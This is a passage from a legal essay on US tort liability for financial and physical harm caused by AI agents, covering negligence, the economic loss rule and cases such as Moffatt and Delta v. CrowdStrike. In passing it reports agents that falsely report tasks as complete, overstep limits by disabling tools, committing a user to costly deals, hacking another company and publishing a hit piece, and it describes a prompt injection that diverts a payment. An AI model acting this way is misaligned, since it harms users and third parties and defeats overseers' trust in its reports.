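# Liability for Physical and Financial Harm Caused by AI Agents

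## AI agents, kinds of harm and the rules for bad information

Liability for the harm that AI agents cause is mostly a matter of tort law, the rules under which someone who suffers a loss can make another person or company pay for it without having a contract with them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, paying a bill or moving a machine, with little human review of each step. Its errors can misinform people, injure them or cost them money. American courts protect people broadly against careless injury to their bodies and property, but only weakly against carelessness that causes purely financial loss. Courts apply separate rules when people are harmed by believing false information, and these rules developed in connection with accountants, surveyors and publishers.

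### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an example from *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a user asks a model to draft an email and then chooses whether to send it. A user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight for a conference also hands over the final decision, and the agent may compare fares across several airlines, enter the payment details and complete the booking before anyone reviews it. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model breaks the goal into steps and issues a tool call, which is a single instruction to another system such as a payment service, a database or a robot controller. The result comes back as text, the model uses it to choose the next call, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it.

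AI agents can make expensive mistakes. Yao retells a March 2026 *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, and he ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

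In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent disabled its own email client to try to keep a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the machine contradicted the report. A study like this can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. These agents also still took most of their direction from people.

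Someone who sues over harm caused by an agent usually has at least two possible defendants. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent. The deployer is the business that uses the agent for itself or its customers. The user is the person who instructs the agent, and may be an employee of the deployer or a customer. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with the developer or the deployer.

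Take a company whose agent handles purchasing and runs the robots in its warehouse. An outside developer built the agent, so the company is the deployer. Four things go wrong:

- (a) The agent quotes a customer a wrong price.
- (b) The agent pays $40,000 to a fraudster after a prompt injection: the fraudster planted text in material the agent reads, and the agent followed the instructions in it.
- (c) The agent wipes a supplier's database. The supplier spends $60,000 rebuilding it and loses $200,000 in sales, and a shop that depended on the supplier loses $30,000 in turn.
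- (d) The agent sends a robot into a visitor, who is hurt and loses $50,000 in wages.

A single software flaw could cause all four harms. Whether the victims recover anything depends much less on the flaw than on what each lost and how the loss reached them.

### Negligence and strict product liability

Negligence is the default basis for liability. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming that person in that way), that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm.

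Courts can decide what counts as reasonable with the Learned Hand test, named after the judge who set it out. Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a defendant is liable only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the harm's expected cost. This is written as B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the company's agent answers 1,000 price queries a year and gets 1 percent of them wrong, and each wrong answer costs a customer $500. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $500, or $5,000 a year. If an automatic check against the price list would catch these errors, leaving it out is negligent if the check costs $2,000 but not if it costs $8,000.

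Causation is harder to prove with AI because a victim may be unable to tell whether careful development would have prevented the error. Herbosch suggests borrowing from medical malpractice law, where courts compensate patients for a lost chance by multiplying the total harm by the probability that the defendant's carelessness caused it. A victim with a $50,000 injury that better testing had a 40 percent chance of preventing would receive $20,000. The European Union considered a presumption of causation to help victims but did not adopt it.

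Foreseeability is also a problem, because a defendant is liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm and no developer can predict which particular mistake a model will make. One reply is that such failures are foreseeable as a class. Yao argues that this may be enough to establish that a developer owed some duty, but that it does not help a court divide fault between a developer and a user who both contributed to the harm.

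Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the manufacturer is liable even if it took every reasonable care. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the rule to mass production. Early in the twentieth century, *MacPherson v. Buick* let injured people sue a car maker with whom they had no contract, but they still had to prove negligence. In 1965 the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of American case law, dropped that requirement for defective products. The typical case was a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, such as a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. When claimants later challenged the design itself (a design defect) or the lack of a warning, most courts went back to weighing risks against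 benefits and asking what was reasonable.

Herbosch notes that most AI errors come from training and that courts would usually treat these as design defects, so even strict liability for an agent may require much the same proof as negligence. Doctors, accountants and others who sell professional services are liable only for negligence, and courts have not settled whether software is a product.

### When the harm comes from words

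Informational harm is harm caused by someone believing or acting on what a system says. Courts have been slow to award damages for it when the speaker was merely careless. *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a section of an Arizona tort treatise, attributes this to a weaker case for liability over careless words than over deliberate fraud, which there is an obvious need to deter.

Still, there is a tort of negligent misrepresentation, and it is valuable to claimants because the economic loss rule otherwise bars most negligence claims for purely financial loss. Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) states it. The Tennessee Court of Appeals' *Charles David Killion v. Johnny Huddleston* (2001) is a good illustration of how the pieces work. Huddleston, a landlord, talked his tenant into putting $50,000 into a vacuum cleaner company. It was a scam run by Huddleston's partner, and Huddleston, who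 had invested too, had never looked into it. The court broke section 552 into four elements:

1. The defendant acts in the course of business, or has a financial interest in the transaction. (Huddleston stood to collect a 32 percent commission.)
2. The defendant supplies false information, meaning to guide the claimant in a business transaction. The information has to concern a past or present fact; opinions and predictions do not count.
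3. The defendant fails to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it.
4. The claimant's reliance on it is justifiable.

The tenant won a judgment for his money. Section 552 also limits who may sue to the person or limited group that the supplier of the information intends to guide, or knows the recipient intends to guide. Harvard's *Economic Harm* reproduces a Massachusetts case in which an investor bought shares after reading an auditor's report and lost the whole investment when the company went bankrupt. The court ruled against the investor because the auditor had not known that this buyer, or any small group of buyers, would use the report for such a purchase.

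Defamation covers injury to reputation. The claimant must show that a false statement of fact about them reached at least one other person and that the speaker was at some fault. Yao describes a software maintainer who rejected a coding agent's contribution in February 2026 and then found that the agent had written and published a personal "hit piece". The operator had given the agent broad freedom and reportedly had not read the post before it was published. Other people read it, so the tort fits the facts fairly well if the statements were false. Fault would be harder to establish, because no person chose the words and a court would have to find fault in how the operator set up the agent.

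Free speech limits how far liability for bad information can extend. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had led them to think were safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost on every theory. The court reasoned that a book as an object may be a product but the ideas in it are not, and that strict liability for ideas would deter people from writing at all. The claimants proposed limiting strict liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but the court saw no workable line between such books and other advice. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it prints, a conclusion the judges reached with the First Amendment in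 mind. In *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, the Ninth Circuit followed *Winter* for car repair manuals and added that strict liability was unavailable anyway because the claimant had lost only money.

It is unclear how far *Winter* protects chatbot developers. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, but a developer's own system composes the chatbot's answers, so the developer has a weaker argument that it merely passes on someone else's text. Claimants are now testing this in court. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit by a man who says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His claim resembles the mushroom case. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a woman's claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University in which her husband died.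 She argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from that claim.

### An airline's chatbot and an insurer's lawsuit

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation to a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled this out. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer, and that it was reasonable to believe one part of a company's website without checking it against another. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission".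 California has since passed a law that takes a similar position. Yao notes that the law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a defense in itself.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48, and recovered the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees. The law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that the decision is low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Its treatment of fault supports this view. Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal inferred carelessness from little more than the wrong answer. A court that always reasoned this way would be applying something close to strict liability while calling it negligence.

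In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois over ChatGPT's advice to Graciela Dela Torre, which the insurer itself never believed. Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024. According to the complaint, as summarized in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she later wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not. She asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer was "gaslighting" her, and it agreed. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce two lawsuits and more than 60 filings, one with a fabricated citation. The insurer is suing for interference with contract, abuse of process and practicing law without a license (Bloomberg Law, *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit*, 2026). It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive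 damages (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*).

Negligent misrepresentation is missing from that list, probably because the insurer paid for the consequences of the advice but only Dela Torre relied on it. Interference with contract requires intent but not reliance by the claimant, and much of the argument is now about whether anyone had that intent. OpenAI says that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for its tool. Nippon has also cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In that report, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

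Stanford Law School's commentary *Designed to Cross* (2026) treats the dispute as a product liability case about a system that was not built to refuse to practice law. That approach would avoid the question of intent, but an insurer that has lost only money would face the same obstacle as the claimant in *Sinai*. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, and both sides have filed briefs on the motion. The suit was still pending in October, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

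### The wrong price

The customer in outcome (a) is in a better position than the insurer because the customer read the quote and acted on it. Suppose the agent quotes $9,000 for a shipment that costs $10,000. The customer, a small business, turns down a rival's offer of $9,500, and the company then insists on $10,000. The company supplied the figure in the course of its business to guide this customer's purchase, and a current price is a present fact. The company was careless if a simple check would have caught the error. The customer's reliance is justifiable so long as the quote was believable, which a price of $9 would not be. A notice that quotes are provisional until a person confirms them would weaken the claim.

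The customer should therefore recover from the company. Under the measure in *Moffatt*, which puts claimants where they would have been without the false statement, the damages are $500, because the customer would have bought from the rival. Contract law may give the customer more. If the quote was an offer and the customer accepted it, the company owes the customer the goods at $9,000. A claim against the developer looks weak, because the developer knew neither the price nor the customer.

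Whether an ordinary seller can be liable for careless misstatements varies by state. The Tennessee Supreme Court has held that negligent misrepresentation is not limited to professionals, so an ordinary seller can be liable. But a Pennsylvania opinion on FindLaw describes a narrower approach, drawn from Illinois cases, that allows recovery only against those in the business of supplying information to guide others. A company that sells goods would probably fall outside that group, and the customer would have to rely on a contract claim.

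### A tool call has no listener

All of these rules depend on a person receiving the information. Negligent misrepresentation requires someone who relied on the statement, and defamation requires someone who read or heard it. The free-speech concern in *Winter* is about the exchange of ideas between people, who can doubt what they read. When the company's agent sends $40,000 to the fraudster, the payment service checks the credentials and moves the money. Likewise, the database executes a delete command when it receives one from the agent. The supplier did not rely on a false statement, and the visitor never heard one.

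Courts can extend the idea of a listener to include a machine. In the California Court of Appeal's *Thrifty-Tel, Inc. v. Myron Bezenek* (1996), teenagers had used a computer to break into a telephone carrier's system and make long-distance calls. The carrier sued for fraud, although the teenagers had deceived a machine rather than an employee. According to LexPlug's *Thrift-Tel, Inc. v. Myron Bezenek et al*, the resulting rule is that using a confidential access code can be an implied misrepresentation. That rule may help the company against the fraudster, if he can be found, but it doesn't help the supplier or the visitor, because nobody deceived them.

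*Winter* suggests that tool calls should be treated as products. Several courts had held that aeronautical charts are products, and the Ninth Circuit left those decisions standing. It compared a chart to a compass, which can also injure people by misdirecting them, and added that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be similar. A tool call is even less like a book than a chart or compass is, because a pilot reads the chart before turning the plane, while a tool call can take effect without anyone reading it.

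Agents also talk, and one task can involve both kinds of harm. The Davos agent made its sponsorship promise in words, and the organizers believed it. Yao classifies the stages of an incident separately, which seems right. The warehouse agent's quote falls under the rules for bad information, but its payment, delete command and instruction to the robot do not. People who suffered losses from those actions have to rely on ordinary negligence, product liability, contract or payment law. In negligence and product liability, a court will want to know early on what kind of loss they suffered.

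## The economic loss rule and how it limits negligence claims

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or damage to the claimant's own property. Under the economic loss rule, claimants generally cannot recover it in negligence or product liability. The visitor struck by the warehouse robot lost $50,000 in wages because of the injury, so the visitor can claim the wages along with the medical bills. The shop that lost $30,000 because its supplier could not operate generally cannot recover that money, since the agent hurt nobody at the shop and damaged nothing the shop owned.

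Lawyers use the name "economic loss rule" for two different rules. The stranger rule stops people from suing over financial losses carelessly caused by someone they have no contract with. The contract rule stops people who do have a contract from using tort law to get more than the contract gives them. Courts often treat the two as one, which causes problems because the reasons for them differ. A court can tell a business that it should have negotiated better terms with its software vendor, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a shop that had no occasion to negotiate with the warehouse company whose carelessness caused its loss.

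### The stranger rule

The standard American authority is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision. Flint and his partners had chartered a steamship for a fixed period. Its owners sent it to the Robins dry dock for routine maintenance, where workers carelessly damaged the propeller and put the ship out of use for two more weeks. The charterers owed no rent for that time, but they lost the profit they would have made with the ship. They sued the dry dock and lost. Justice Holmes reasoned that the dry dock had wronged the ship's owners, and that the charterers' contract with those owners did not make the dry dock liable to the charterers too.

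New York's highest court reached a similar result for careless words in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company, and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent and people inside the company had falsified the books. Ultramares lent Stern money in reliance on the certificate and lost it when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for the accountants' negligence, but the court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Cardozo feared that a single blunder could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." The court did allow a new trial on the fraud claim. Section 552 is somewhat more generous to lenders,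 because it allows negligence claims by a limited group of intended recipients.

Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability is now the usual justification for the stranger rule. That justification fits *Robins* poorly, because the case involved one set of charterers and an easily calculated two-week loss. Courts still apply the rule in such cases, mostly because a fixed limit is easier to administer than a case-by-case inquiry into how far an accident's effects spread.

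*Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) involved many more claimants. In October 2015 gas began escaping from an underground storage facility near Porter Ranch, a Los Angeles neighborhood, and the leak lasted almost four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court refused to let businesses that had lost only income sue the gas company in negligence. The businesses had proposed limiting the claims to those within five miles of the facility, but the court thought any such line would be arbitrary, since the losses extended beyond it and would also have reached the businesses' own employees and suppliers.

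Sharkey (2024), in *Tort Theory and the Restatements*, finds two practical considerations behind the decision, deterrence and insurance. The court tried to give companies a reason to consider the harm they do to others without exposing them to open-ended claims that might discourage useful activity altogether. Businesses also have reason to insure against interruptions anyway, since these happen even when nobody has been careless. The court expected that denying recovery would lead more businesses near gas facilities, dams or shipping lanes to buy such insurance.

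The insurance argument depends on facts that judges rarely check. The trial judge in the gas leak litigation had allowed the businesses' claims, partly because the risk seemed unlike those covered by ordinary business-interruption insurance, while the gas company could have insured against it. Sharkey calls much of the courts' reasoning about insurance armchair empiricism and suggests that the parties submit evidence. Such evidence would also help in a case about an AI agent. A shop can in principle insure against a computer failure at its supplier, but traditional business-interruption policies often pay only after physical damage, and a small shop may never have heard of the specialized cyber policies that cover more.

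### The contract rule

*East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the leading case on the contract rule, also involved ships. Delaval designed and built the turbines for four supertankers. When components failed and damaged the turbines, the companies that had chartered the tankers claimed more than $8 million for repairs and lost income. No other property was damaged and nobody was hurt. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty, in negligence or in strict liability, to keep a product from damaging itself. A buyer whose turbine breaks has received less than it paid for, and warranty law, which covers a seller's promises about quality, already deals with that. If tort law took over such disputes, Justice Blackmun wrote, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort." The Court was applying maritime law, but most states follow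 the same rule for products.

An agent that crashes, or uses up its computing budget without finishing the job, is legally much like a turbine that damages only itself. The deployer has lost the value of what it bought and must seek recovery under its contract rather than in tort. A tort claim becomes possible when a defective product damages other property. In *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a net and a skiff added to a fishing boat by its first user counted as other property, so the boat's later owner could sue in tort for their loss when a defect in the boat destroyed them. A deployer whose agent ruins equipment bought from someone else could make the same argument, as perhaps could one whose agent destroys its files, if data count as property.

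Subject to exceptions, Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* (2020) bars tort liability for economic loss caused by negligence in negotiating or performing a contract between the parties. Suppose the developer sets up the company's purchasing agent carelessly, the agent orders too little stock for the holidays, and the company loses sales. The company can sue for breach of contract if the developer broke a promise about how the agent would perform, but it can't also sue for negligence over the same lost sales.

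The reason is that the parties could have settled the matter in advance. For example, the developer might offer the agent for $24,000 a year with limited liability, or for $40,000 a year with responsibility for all of the company's losses. A company with good backups and a manager who reviews large orders might sensibly take the cheaper version. If it could then sue in tort for the losses it had agreed to bear, the developer would have to charge everyone closer to $40,000. This reasoning is strongest for two large businesses with lawyers and much weaker for a small company that clicked through standard terms, although courts normally enforce the contract rule against small companies too.

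### The exceptions

Both rules have exceptions, and most of them depend on the defendant having taken on some responsibility toward the particular claimant. The broadest exception covers special relationships, such as professional engagements, that create a duty to protect against financial loss. For example, a client can sue a lawyer in negligence for missing a filing deadline even though the two have a contract and the client has lost only money. American courts have been unwilling to treat software suppliers as professionals, so this exception may not extend to an AI agent that does bookkeeping or drafts contracts. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to create a tort of computer malpractice for a business whose accounting system never worked properly.

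Another exception, negligent misrepresentation, is the one that helps the customer who received the wrong price. A related exception covers services that the defendant performs for the claimant's benefit under a contract with someone else. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a California notary prepared a will but failed to have it properly witnessed, which made it invalid. The woman who was supposed to inherit the whole estate received one-eighth of it. She had never hired the notary, but the California Supreme Court allowed her claim because the whole purpose of the work was to benefit her. The Restatement's version of the exception is narrower because it requires the claimant to have relied on the service. A similar claim could arise if an employer used an AI agent to enroll its staff in a pension plan and the agent left one of them out.

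The economic loss rule also offers little protection to people who cause losses on purpose. Fraud is the usual example, and a victim can sometimes sue for it despite having a contract with the wrongdoer. In *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that a party can sue for fraudulent concealment in the performance of a contract if the wrong is independent of the contractual duties and exposes the victim to risks the parties did not reasonably contemplate.

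This exception is harder to apply when an AI agent causes the loss and no human meant any harm. An agent might lie to a seller to get a discount while everyone at the developer and the deployer believed it was negotiating honestly. The same lie by an employee would be fraud, but here the seller may have only a negligence claim, which the economic loss rule may bar. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would expand the duty of care to economic injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

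### How the states differ

California starts from the general rule but has a well-developed test for exceptions. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant rented space at an airport from Sonoma County. The county hired a contractor to work on the heating and air conditioning, the contractor finished late, and the restaurant lost business. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor. The California Supreme Court let it sue for negligence after weighing six factors, developed from *Biakanja*:

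1. how far the transaction was intended to affect the claimant;
2. how foreseeable the harm was;
3. how certain it is that the claimant suffered a loss;
4. how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to that loss;
5. how morally blameworthy the conduct was;
6. whether liability would help prevent future harm.

The gas leak decision rejected an open-ended reading of the list, under which a claimant could make a decent case on several of the factors after almost any serious accident. The court explained that the restaurant had been an intended beneficiary of the contractor's work, whereas the businesses near Porter Ranch were not intended beneficiaries of any transaction that the gas company had carried out badly, and foreseeability alone could not make up for that.

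New Jersey gives foreseeability more weight. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a dangerous chemical escaped from a railway tank car near Newark airport, and the authorities evacuated the surrounding area, including an airline's terminal. The airline lost bookings but suffered no physical damage. The New Jersey Supreme Court allowed its negligence claim, holding that a defendant can owe a duty to an identifiable class of people if it knows or has reason to know that its carelessness could harm them financially. The class must be particularly foreseeable, which depends on factors such as who is likely to be there and what they are doing. Motorists held up by the evacuation would not qualify. Few other states allow claims for purely financial loss this broadly.

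Florida has narrowed the rule. After two hurricanes in 2004, a condominium association sued its insurance broker on discovering that it might have only about half the coverage the broker had led it to expect. In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), the Florida Supreme Court held that the economic loss rule applies only in product liability cases. The practical change is limited because, as a concurring justice pointed out, ordinary contract principles still require a claimant to show a tort independent of the breach of contract, and many Florida courts have continued to require this. A claimant who has no contract with the defendant must still establish a duty of care. In 2010, the same court allowed commercial fishermen to sue over pollution in Tampa Bay because their livelihood gave them a special interest in those waters that the general public lacked.

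Georgia is stricter. In one case there, bar applicants sued a company whose software played a part in misreporting their exam results. LexPlug's *Murray v. Ilg Techs., LLC* reports that the economic loss rule applied even though the applicants had no contract with the company. The company's scoring duties came from its agreement with the state's Office of Bar Admissions, and the court found no special relationship between the company and the applicants. A deployer that used an agent to grade applicants or screen tenants in Georgia could cite this case in its defense, at least against a negligence claim.

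### *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

A lawsuit, also in Georgia, shows why the contract rule matters when software fails. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs on its customers' computers. The update crashed more than eight million Windows machines. Falcon is not an AI agent, but the failure resembles one that an agent could cause, because the update took effect on other companies' systems before anyone there had reviewed it.

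Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. It claims losses of roughly $500 million from the outage, which is $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs less $50 million saved on fuel, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. CrowdStrike disputes how much of this loss it caused. It says Delta turned down offers of help, and both CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the airline's aging computer systems for the slow recovery. Delta took five days to restore service, while American and United were almost back to normal within three.

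Delta and CrowdStrike had signed a subscription agreement in June 2022. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the agreement limited liability and excluded consequential damages, which are knock-on losses such as lost profits. Fortune (2024) reported that CrowdStrike's lawyers put the limit in the "single-digit millions". If that limit applied to the whole claim, Delta would recover less than 2 percent of it.

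This explains why only one of the nine counts that Delta Air Lines (2024) brought in October was for breach of contract. The others included computer trespass, gross negligence, strict product liability and fraud. CrowdStrike moved to dismiss most of the tort claims under the economic loss rule but did not challenge the contract claim, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims*. A defendant that expects to pay at most a few million dollars on a contract claim has little reason to contest it early.

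Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on May 16, 2025. Delta had by then withdrawn its product liability count and a claim under Georgia's business practices statute. The judge rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule and remarked that the two companies were "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have contracted out of it, as quoted in Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Several tort claims nevertheless survived, each for its own reason:

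- **Gross negligence,** meaning an extreme lack of care. Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and CrowdStrike's president had publicly admitted that the company did something "horribly wrong." Bad conduct alone does not get a claimant around the contract rule, however. By CrowdStrike's account in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, this claim survived because Delta had alleged a "confidential relationship", a kind of special relationship that the judge noted courts rarely find between businesses dealing at arm's length.
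- **Computer trespass,** under a Georgia statute. Delta said that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike knowingly installed this one anyway. Delta's broader argument, which TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge* describes, was that CrowdStrike had broken duties that existed independently of the contract. A ban on entering other people's computers without permission is a good example of such a duty.
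- **A narrow fraud claim,** over an alleged promise not to create an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. Reports conflict on this one. Transportation Today describes the fraud claims as dismissed outright, while KSL reports that a narrowed version survived. The second account fits the judge's quoted words better, because she specifically rejected claims about statements made before the June 2022 agreement.

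The ruling is a modest victory for Delta. A Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only when it is certain to fail, and AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes the judge's reference to the "indulgent standards" she had to apply. Delta still has to prove its allegations, including the confidential relationship. If it does, the damages could be large. Courts in many states, including Georgia, generally refuse to let a contract excuse a party's gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and Delta could use that principle to challenge the cap. CrowdStrike's lawyer maintains that Georgia law will limit any damages to the single-digit millions. In its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike said the case was still in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence.

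Delta's passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so their lawsuit might have tested the stranger rule. If each of the 1.4 million people whose travel was disrupted had spent $200 on meals and hotels, the claims from this one airline's customers would total $280 million. The courts never reached the rule. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit because the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides such state-law claims (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal with the single word "affirmed" and a reference to a court rule. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

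The outage has also led to a dispute over the insurance that victims are supposed to rely on. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer has refused to pay United Airlines for its losses, arguing that third parties have already compensated the airline in full. This objection to double payment doesn't suggest that outages are uninsurable, but it means that even a well-insured victim may need to go to court.

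### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities in agent contracts

Because of the contract rule, the wording of an agent contract often determines which business bears a loss. Four kinds of term matter most. A disclaimer removes promises about quality, so a bad decision by the agent may not be a breach. An exclusion of consequential damages prevents recovery of knock-on losses. A cap limits the damages that can still be recovered. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if someone else sues it.

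A contract can exclude some kinds of damages and cap the rest. One quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, in a dispute between Chatham and Milhaus, excluded consequential damages and lost profits for both sides and capped other damages at the total fees due under the agreement. Suppose the warehouse company has similar terms with its developer and pays $24,000 for a one-year contract. The agent fails for two days in breach of the developer's promises, and the company spends $10,000 on temporary staff and loses $90,000 in profit on missed sales. The exclusion bars recovery of the $90,000. The $10,000 is probably a direct loss and is below the cap, so the company would recover $10,000 of its $100,000 loss. If the temporary staff had cost $30,000, the cap would limit recovery to $24,000.

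These terms bind only the parties that agreed to them. The injured visitor can sue the developer for the full amount of a valid claim, whatever the developer's contract with the company provides. Indemnities determine whether the business that is sued can recover what it pays from the other. Suppose the supplier wins $60,000 from the warehouse company for the wiped database, and the company wants the developer to reimburse it. CrowdStrike reports that its customer contracts generally include an indemnity against claims that its products infringe intellectual property rights. An indemnity limited in that way would not cover the warehouse company's loss. If the company had promised to indemnify the developer against any claim arising from the company's use of the agent, the company would have to pay whichever of them the supplier sued, though the developer would bear the risk that the company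 could not afford to reimburse it.

Failures still cost a vendor money when its liability is capped. CrowdStrike's quarterly report and its *Commitments and Contingencies* filing together record about $196 million in expenses, after insurance, from the outage and related matters up to April 2026. That is many times what its lawyers say it could owe Delta. The company described its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and entirely covered by insurance, so most of the money evidently went elsewhere, including to lawyers and other professional services.

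Besides the restrictions on excusing gross negligence, the Uniform Commercial Code also limits what a business can disclaim. The Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, presumes that it is unconscionable to exclude consequential damages for bodily injury caused by consumer goods. It makes no such presumption about excluding commercial losses. A homeowner hurt by a robot is therefore much better protected against these exclusions than a company that lost a week's revenue. It is uncertain whether the Code applies to an agent supplied as an online service, since courts often treat such services as something other than goods.

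### Which rule applies to a loss

A lawyer classifying a loss caused by an agent could work through these questions in order:

1. Did the loss follow from injury to the claimant's own body or damage to the claimant's own property? If so, ordinary negligence and product liability rules apply, unless the only thing damaged was the defective product itself.
2. Does the claimant have a contract with the defendant that covers the matter? If so, its terms come first, and a tort claim for financial loss needs a duty that exists independently of the contract.
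3. Did the defendant cause the loss deliberately or by fraud? If so, the economic loss rule is unlikely to protect the defendant.
4. Did the claimant rely on information or a service that the defendant supplied for the benefit of the claimant or a small group?
5. Does the state recognize some other special relationship, or a looser test such as New Jersey's?
6. Does a statute, such as a payment law, provide a separate claim?

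If every answer is no, the defendant owes nothing. The claimant can still turn to its own insurer or another party it has a contract with.

The shop's claim fails at almost every step. The database belonged to the supplier, so the shop is in the position of the charterers in *Robins*, who lost money because of damage to a ship they did not own. The shop has no contract with the warehouse company or the developer, and neither meant to harm it. The agent did not supply it with information or services. *J'Aire* does not help, because the agent was buying goods for the warehouse company and nobody intended those purchases to benefit the shop. In Florida, the economic loss rule would not bar the shop's claim, because the claim is for negligence, but the shop would still have to show that the company owed it a duty of care.

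The shop's best chance is in New Jersey. If the company knew that the supplier served only three shops, none of which could open without it, the shop might belong to a particularly foreseeable class. Without knowledge like that, the claim probably fails there too. No general statute covers the loss, because the agent neither took the shop's money nor touched its computers.

The shop's remaining option is to sue the supplier. If the supplier promised to make deliveries and missed them, the shop can sue for breach of contract, unless their agreement excuses delays caused by computer failures or excludes lost profits. If the supplier has to pay the full $30,000, it will want to add that sum to its own claim against the warehouse company. Without a contract between the supplier and the warehouse company, the success of that claim depends heavily on whether erasing a database counts as property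 damage.

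## Injury and property damage by machines that agents control

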